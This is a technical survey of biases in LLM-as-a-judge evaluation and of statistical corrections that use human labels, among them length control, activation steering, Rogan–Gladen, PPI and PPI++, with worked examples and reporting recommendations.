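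Typed decision models return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text, which makes them fast and cheap. Most are language models fine-tuned for this purpose. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) ran eight of these models and seven ordinary judges through 12 bias tests based on CALM. After subtracting ordinary inconsistency, they called a model biased only if the remaining effect was clearly above 5% of verdicts.

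Each of the eight typed models was biased in at least three tests, and one was biased in eight. All of them were sensitive to the order of the answers, even though every prompt included an instruction to ignore it. Swapping the answers changed up to 24% of their verdicts beyond ordinary inconsistency, compared with at most 6% for the ordinary judges from 2026. Averaging over both orders removes this bias by design but doubles the cost. It changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points. A typical 2026 language-model judge costs 37 times as much as the typed models, so they remain much cheaper even at double the cost.

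Fine-tuning may also have added a bias. A false claim that most people preferred the worse answer changed 6% of the verdicts of Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model, and 26% and 27% of the verdicts of two typed models built on it.

Emotional tone had the largest effect. Rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone lowered a typical typed model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Both answers in each pair were correct, and the better one was better only because it was clearer and more coherent. If the rewrite made that answer less clear, some of the changed verdicts were justified.

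The citation test shows why it matters which answer has the trait. A typical typed model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when Lukassen and colleagues added an invented citation to the worse answer, and fell to 41% when they added one to the better answer. The models were avoiding citations, and a test with citations only on the worse answers would have made this look like good judgement.

The probability a model gives its verdict partly predicts whether the verdict is reliable. In most tests, the altered prompts reversed 30% of verdicts given with a probability below 0.6 and 3% of those above 0.9. An evaluator could send the uncertain cases to a second judge, but this would miss the effects of tone or of a citation on the better answer, which reversed even confident verdicts.

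### Steering a judge's activations

Another way to change a judge is to intervene in its internal computation. Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues tried this against self-preference in *Breaking the Mirror* (2025). Llama 3.1 8B compared its own summaries of news articles with GPT-3.5's, and a majority vote of three outside models determined which summary was better. The researchers averaged Llama's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, separately for biased and unbiased choices. They used the difference between the two averages as a steering vector, adding it to the activations in a middle layer while Llama judged. They also found a vector by optimisation, adjusting it until Llama made the desired choices.

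In the version that hid who wrote each summary, both vectors reversed 97% of the choices where Llama preferred its own summary without justification, while fine-tuning reversed 49% and a reminder in the prompt reversed none. But the averaged vector also reversed 87% of the choices where Llama's own summary was better. The optimised vector reversed 47% of these, along with half of the choices where Llama had correctly preferred GPT-3.5's summary.

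Suppose that in 100 comparisons Llama correctly chooses its own summary 60 times, incorrectly chooses it 20 times, and correctly chooses the rival's 20 times. The averaged vector would correct about 19 errors and create about 57 new ones, so accuracy would drop from 80% to 42%. Fine-tuning would leave it at about 81%.

Barzdukas and colleagues suggest that self-preference involves several directions in activation space, or a nonlinear pattern, so a single vector can't isolate it. A simpler explanation for the averaged vector's results may be that it pushes Llama toward the rival's summary. It reversed most of Llama's choices of its own summary, right or wrong, but only 23% of its correct choices of the rival's. The biased and unbiased examples probably differed in which summary Llama chose as well as in whether the choice was fair.

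### Controlling for length and style

Leaderboards often leave the judge alone and remove the effect of a trait statistically. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, did this for AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a GPT-4 judge compares each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. They fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts:

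Pr(model beats baseline) = σ(*m* + *w* tanh(*d* / *s*) + *t*)

Here *m* is the model's strength relative to the baseline, *d* is how much longer its answer is, *s* is the standard deviation of that difference, *w* is the weight of length, and *t* adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction. The tanh function levels off, so a very large difference in length counts for little more than a large one. To get the corrected win rate, they set *d* to zero for every instruction and average the predicted probabilities.

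Suppose *m* + *t* is −0.2, *w* is 0.8 and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer. The total is −0.2 + 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.41, which gives a 60% chance of winning. If the answers were equally long, the total would be −0.2 and the chance of winning would be 45%.

The correction made the benchmark harder to game. Asking GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or detailed had moved its win rate between 22.9% and 64.3%. After the correction, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction worked less well for Claude 2.1, whose range shrank only from 15.2 points to 12.1. The correlation between the benchmark's ranking of models and that of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Dubois and colleagues note that those voters may have superficial preferences of their own.

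The same method works for other traits. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which introduced Arena-Hard, describes a regression that estimates each model's strength along with the effects of length and Markdown features. Length had the most influence. The adjustment can be large compared with the differences researchers care about. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), length control lowered the proposed training method's score on hard prompts from 20.40 to 17.30. After the adjustment, the method led the closest competing length-control method by 0.37.

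### When length is part of the answer

The main objection to length control is that a longer answer may be longer because it is better. If one medical summary includes a warning that another omits, the warning is the reason to prefer the longer summary. A regression that controls only for length can't distinguish that warning from padding, but the judges often can. When Soumik cut thorough answers to about 40% of their length, each of the five judges preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time.

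Dubois and colleagues tested their own method with an attack that made the regression badly confuse length with quality. They cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left intact only strong answers about as long as the baseline's. The regression attributed the losses to shortness and predicted that GPT-4 would do well at equal length. This correction raised its win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Penalising large length weights lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate.

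Setting the trait equal is reasonable when the trait is unrelated to the quality being measured. It suits comparing the factual accuracy of models that differ mainly in how much they elaborate. It is riskier for summaries, because covering more of the source takes more words. An evaluator could instead measure coverage separately, or learn from human labels how much length should count, as reweighting does.

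For personas, length and style are often part of what the judge should assess. A model playing a curt lighthouse keeper is out of character if it replies in four paragraphs, and a score that predicts the verdict at equal length would not fully count that failure.

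## Correcting a biased score with human labels

An evaluator can correct a biased judge's score without changing the judge or its verdicts. This requires a calibration set, which is a sample of responses that both people and the judge have labelled. The evaluator uses the judge's mistakes on this sample to estimate how far off its score is on the remaining responses.

### Solving the pass-rate equation

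The simplest correction solves the pass-rate equation for the model's true accuracy:

*θ* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

Here *p* is the judge's pass rate, *q*₀ its specificity and *q*₁ its sensitivity. This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Jain and colleagues applied the same equation to 14 judges at once in their regression.

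The lenient judge in the earlier example had a specificity of 0.25 and a sensitivity of 0.96, and it passed 89.7% of the responses from a model that was right 70% of the time. With those error rates, the formula gives the correct accuracy, 0.147 / 0.21 = 0.70. But an evaluator has to estimate the error rates, and small errors in the estimates can change the result. An evaluator who estimated the specificity as 0.30 would get 0.197 / 0.26, or about 0.76. One who had the right specificity but estimated the sensitivity as 0.92 would get about 0.86.

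The estimates move this much because the correction divides by Youden's *J*, and so multiplies any error in the pass rate by 1/*J*, which is almost 5 for this judge. A one-point error in specificity moves the estimate by about (1 − *θ*)/*J*, or 1.4 points, and a one-point error in sensitivity by about *θ*/*J*, or 3.3 points.

A confidence interval therefore has to include the uncertainty in the calibration set. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, provide one. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, its margin is

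1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)²*q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + *θ*²*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁ ) / *J*

where *n* is the number of responses that only the judge graded, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of wrong and correct responses in the calibration set. Suppose the lenient judge grades 5,000 responses and people label another 100, of which 70 are correct. An interval that ignored the calibration set would be 89.7% plus or minus 0.8 points. The corrected estimate is 70% plus or minus 27 points. The 100 human labels on their own would give 70% plus or minus 9.

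Lee and colleagues tested their interval in simulations with a better judge, with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7. With 1,000 judged responses and 200 labels, intervals based on the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values where the judge's errors cancelled out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

The paper also shows when the correction is more precise than the human labels alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% for the correction to be more precise at even one level of true model accuracy. At 90%, it is more precise when the model's true accuracy is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena votes met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. On AlpacaEval, an easier task, even GPT-4.1-mini met it.

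An evaluator who can influence which responses people label can narrow the interval. Suppose the judge from the simulations passes 70% of responses, which implies that a third of the responses are wrong. The rule that Lee and colleagues derive then allots about three labels to wrong responses for every four to correct ones. This is difficult to apply because nobody knows which responses are wrong before labelling them.

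### Subtracting the judge's average error

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, avoids dividing by *J*. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as a general way of combining many machine predictions with a few human labels. It subtracts the judge's average error on the calibration set from the raw score:

*θ* = *p* − (*c* − *h*)

where *c* is the share of the calibration set that the judge passed and *h* is the share that people passed. Suppose people pass 70 of 100 randomly chosen responses and the lenient judge passes 90 of the same 100. The judge's average error is 0.20, and the corrected score is 0.897 − 0.20, or about 0.70.

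A weak judge can make this estimate noisier than the human labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ therefore adds a weight, *λ*:

*θ* = *h* + *λ*(*p* − *c*)

The method starts from the human result and adjusts it if the judge's pass rate suggests that the calibration set was unusually easy or hard. If the judge passed 95% of the calibration set but only 89.7% of the other responses, the calibration set was probably too easy, so the method lowers the estimate. The adjustment is multiplied by a weight, where 1 gives ordinary PPI and 0 ignores the judge. The method uses the weight that minimises the estimate's variance. For the lenient judge, that weight is about 0.48.

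*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the variance of each estimator. For pass-or-fail verdicts, PPI++ is as precise as any standard estimator can be in large samples, PPI is less precise, and Rogan–Gladen is the least precise. The table applies these formulas to the lenient judge and to the stricter one from *Beyond Case Law*, which had the official answers to questions about legislation. The figures assume human labels for 100 randomly chosen responses and an unlimited number of judged responses.

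| 95% margin of error (points) | Lenient judge, *J* = 0.21 | Legislation judge, *J* = 0.82 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 26.9 | 7.6 |
| PPI | 9.1 | 6.4 |
| PPI++ | 8.5 | 5.7 |

With a good judge, all three corrections improve on the human labels. With the lenient one, only PPI++ does, and barely.

Chen and colleagues also tested the estimators on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. They used 10% of the votes for calibration and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judge the rest. The judges did poorly, with a *J* between 0.14 and 0.46. In three of the six combinations of judge and opponent, the 90% interval from the raw scores missed the true win rate in all 1,000 random splits. PPI++ intervals contained it about as often as they should and were 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 76 to 96 points for Rogan–Gladen.

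That comparison makes PPI++ look somewhat better than it is. Even with only 41 to 49 votes in each calibration set, a standard 90% interval from those votes alone would be about 23 to 26 points wide. PPI++ was a much better correction, but the judges were so weak that the evaluator could have left them out and used only the votes.

These results apply to binary verdicts. When a judge gives ratings on a scale, its ratings may not be linearly related to human ratings, and a more flexible regression can then give more precise estimates than PPI++.

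### Reusing error rates from another model

Rogan–Gladen can correct a new model's score using labels from another model, as long as the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for both. PPI needs fresh labels for each new model because the judge's average error depends on how accurate the model is. Suppose people label responses from a model that is right half the time. The lenient judge passes 85.5% of them, an average error of 35.5 points. Subtracting that error from the 89.7% pass rate of the model that is right 70% of the time gives 54%, which is far too low. Rogan–Gladen still gives 70% if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are unchanged, which Lee and colleagues consider a reasonable assumption when the judge and its prompt stay the same.

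The assumption fails if one model's errors are harder to spot, or if the judge favours one model's style. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examines the consequences. If an evaluator corrects model A's score with error rates measured on model B, the result is off by

(*θ*Δ*q*₁ − (1 − *θ*)Δ*q*₀) / *J*

where *θ* is A's true accuracy, Δ*q*₁ and Δ*q*₀ are the judge's sensitivity and specificity for A minus those for B, and *J* is measured on B. More labels from B do not reduce this error.

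In Fiedler's simulations, model B was 5 points more accurate than model A, and the judge's sensitivity equalled its specificity. One set of runs varied the judge's *J* while keeping it 0.05 higher for B than for A. Even at moderate values of *J*, the shared Rogan–Gladen intervals contained the true difference too rarely, and the bias grew as *J* fell. A second set fixed *J* at 0.3 for A and raised it for B. By the time the gap reached 0.3, the shared correction was more biased than the raw scores and its intervals were less reliable. PPI++ with labels from both models stayed close to its intended 95% coverage in the first set and was comparatively stable in the second.

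The error can be large. In an invented example, A is right 70% of the time and B 75%, and *J* is 0.3 for A and 0.6 for B. The judge passes 56% of A's answers and 65% of B's. Correcting both pass rates with the judge's error rates on A's answers widens the gap from 9 points to 30, six times the true difference.

Fiedler then used real answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of hard multiple-choice questions. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning without the final answer letter and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The answer key supplied the true labels, and a third of the questions served for calibration. The shared correction used labels only for Qwen's answers, as if Qwen were an established model and Gemma 3 a new one with no labels yet. PPI++ used the same total number of labels, divided between the two models. The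 separate Rogan–Gladen correction used twice as many.

| Gemma 3 minus Qwen 2.5 (points) | True | Raw | Rogan–Gladen, shared | Rogan–Gladen, separate | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 | +13.7 |
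| Law, Mistral Large | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | −13.0 | +1.1 |
| Law, Gemma 4 | +2.6 | −4.0 | −8.1 | −5.6 | +1.0 |
| Engineering, Mistral Large | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | −7.3 | +4.4 |
| Engineering, Gemma 4 | +1.2 | +1.2 | +2.9 | +2.3 | +5.5 |

In biology, Gemma 3 was the better model, but the shared correction with Mistral Large put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from −49 to −19. The raw scores also put it behind. When two models share error rates, the specificity terms cancel and the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by *J*. Sharing can therefore magnify a difference with the wrong sign but cannot reverse it. In all eight rows, the shared correction is further from the truth than the raw scores.

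Fiedler highlights the judges' low specificity for Gemma 3 in biology, but their sensitivity differs more between the models. Mistral Large passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's, and Gemma 4 also passed 74.6% of Gemma 3's. This match suggests the cause lies in Gemma 3's responses, perhaps because many contained little reasoning once the answer letter was removed.

PPI++ did better than the raw scores in six of the eight rows. In the other two, the raw scores were right by luck. In law, for example, Mistral Large gave the two models about 72% and 70% when their true accuracies were 33% and 31%, so two errors of about 39 points cancelled. In biology, PPI++ had the right sign but roughly tripled the true gap, and with Mistral Large its interval excluded the true value. PPI++ relies mostly on the calibration set when a judge is weak, so the third of the biology questions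 that had labels may have happened to favour Gemma 3.

Fiedler recommends measuring *J* separately for each model, and sharing error rates only if the difference is small. This check would have caught the problem in biology, where the difference was clearly not zero for either judge, but not the one in maths. There, the interval for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction still gave a confident result in the wrong direction. The check also requires human labels for both models, so sharing saves much less labelling than intended.

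### Putting bounds on the judge's errors

Estimates of a judge's error rates can be implausible when there are few labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) limits this problem with constrained maximum likelihood. The method finds the combination of true accuracy, sensitivity and specificity that makes all the observed labels most probable, while keeping sensitivity and specificity within bounds.

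The bounds come from the human labels. If people find 30 wrong responses and the judge marks 8 of them as wrong, the 75% credible interval for its specificity is about 19% to 37%. More labels tighten the bounds.

On data sets of toxic comments and unsafe responses, the method had up to about 9% lower mean squared error than PPI++ and similar estimators. Squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, so this is equivalent to having about 10% more labels. A version that groups responses by the judge's confidence and sets separate bounds for each group had up to about 30% lower error, equivalent to having roughly 40% more labels. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

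Constraining the error rates introduces some bias. Shen and colleagues show that if the evaluator fixes them at slightly wrong values, the bias remains however much data there is, so with enough labels the unconstrained method is more accurate. Their theory covers fixed values, not the intervals they use in practice, which they derive from the same labels as the final estimate.

### How many human labels a judge can save

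The saving depends on *ρ*², the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. With PPI++, each human label is worth

1 / (1 − *ρ*²(1 − *m*/*N*))

labels, where *m* is the number of human labels and *N* the total number of responses. For the lenient judge *ρ*² is 0.10, so 100 labels do the work of at most 111. For the legislation judge it is about 0.58, and 100 labels can do the work of about 235. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests that a judge is worth including if *ρ*² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use below 0.2. Arawjo's software, evalstats, won't report corrected results with fewer than 15 human labels.

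Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate at the task than the model it is grading, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of human labels needed for the same precision by more than half. This limit holds no matter how many responses the judge grades.

Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the judge answers it independently and fails the model whenever they disagree. Exactly one of them is right in each disagreement. If the judge is no more accurate than the model, it is right in at most half of the disagreements, so at least half of its "wrong" verdicts are mistakes. For example, if both are right 90% of the time and never make the same mistake, the judge fails 20% of the model's answers, and half of those are correct. Even in this best case, the squared correlation *ρ*² between the judge's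 verdicts and the human labels is only 0.44, so each human label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge.

The proof assumes that scores are binary and that people label a random sample, though a slightly weaker result holds when the judge gives continuous scores. In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found savings above a factor of two only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

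The limit matters most for new models, which are often better than any available judge. It matters less when checking an answer is easier than producing it. The legislation judge can exceed the limit because it had the official answers, and a judge that compares a summary with its source has a similar advantage. Knowing the judge's error rates in advance would also avoid the limit, but the biology test went wrong because it took them from another model.

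Even a modest reduction in the number of human labels needed can be useful. Divekar (2026), *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimated how many of the top four results of a shopping search were relevant. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgements of 60,000 searches to 30 human-labelled ones lowered the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, about what 48 human labels alone would give. The judgements cost $946, but judging only 3,000 searches would have lowered the error almost as much. The same method ranked three versions of a live search system using 100 human labels, and a test on customers confirmed the ranking.

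### When people disagree for good reasons

All these corrections treat the human label as the truth, but some responses have more than one defensible label. For example, readers may disagree about whether a sarcastic comment is toxic. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, point out that evaluators usually make raters choose one option even when they find several reasonable. The label then depends partly on how raters choose among those options.

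Suppose that for 40 of 100 comments, both "toxic" and "not toxic" are reasonable labels. If people choose "not toxic" for all 40 and the judge chooses "toxic", prediction-powered inference (PPI) would treat the difference as a 40-point bias and subtract it. The corrected score would match what people would have chosen, but neither it nor the raw score would be the true rate of toxicity.

The same problem affects the choice of judge. Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial models rate toxicity in online comments. The judge that looked best by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for multiple correct answers. They propose letting raters mark every option they find reasonable. For yes-or-no questions, adding a "maybe" option has the same effect if raters use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

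The same problem arises with persona fidelity. The choice of raters also matters. On SummEval, the same summaries would get different scores if a judge were corrected towards the experts' ratings rather than the crowdworkers'.

### What to report with a corrected score

High agreement with people does not justify analysing a judge's raw scores, although many papers report agreement and then do this. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with an agreement rate of *r* can have a bias of up to 1 − *r* in either direction. At 85% agreement, the judge could overrate one model by 15 points and underrate another by the same amount, so only a true difference of more than 30 points would guarantee that it ranks them correctly.

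Statistical tests on raw scores have the same problem. In Arawjo's simulations with biased judges and five-point ratings, false positives were most likely when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90 on common measures such as weighted kappa, a range researchers call almost perfect. The risk returned to normal only when agreement was above 0.99. One likely reason is that a judge with little random error produces precise scores, so even a small bias becomes statistically significant.

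Evaluators who report a corrected score should also report the raw score, the correction method, the number of human labels and how they chose which responses to label. PPI requires a random sample, so labelling whichever responses are convenient can bias the result. The calibration set should exclude responses used to improve the judge's prompt, because the judge will probably do better on them than on new ones. Fiedler also recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and *J* with confidence intervals, and stating which sources of uncertainty the intervals cover.

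For the legislation judge, such a report might state that the judge passed 62% of 5,000 responses, and that PPI++ with 100 randomly chosen human labels gave a corrected accuracy of 72% (95% interval 66% to 78%). Among the 100 labeled responses, the judge passed 61 of the 72 that people accepted, a sensitivity of 85% (75% to 91%), and failed 27 of the 28 that they rejected, a specificity of 96% (82% to 99%).

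A comparison of two models also needs to state the difference in *J* between them, with its interval, and whether they shared a calibration set. If *J* is low or differs between the models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than picking the correction with the most favourable result.

The report should also include the judge's exact prompt, because the error rates may not hold for any other prompt. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested a judge whose prompt included examples of graded answers. When most of the examples were acceptances, the measured accuracy on one video question-answering benchmark rose by 26.8 points, although the judged answers were the same. Using mostly rejections had no comparable effect. The paper recommends balancing the examples, averaging over at least four different sets of them, and rechecking the judge against people for each new kind of material.
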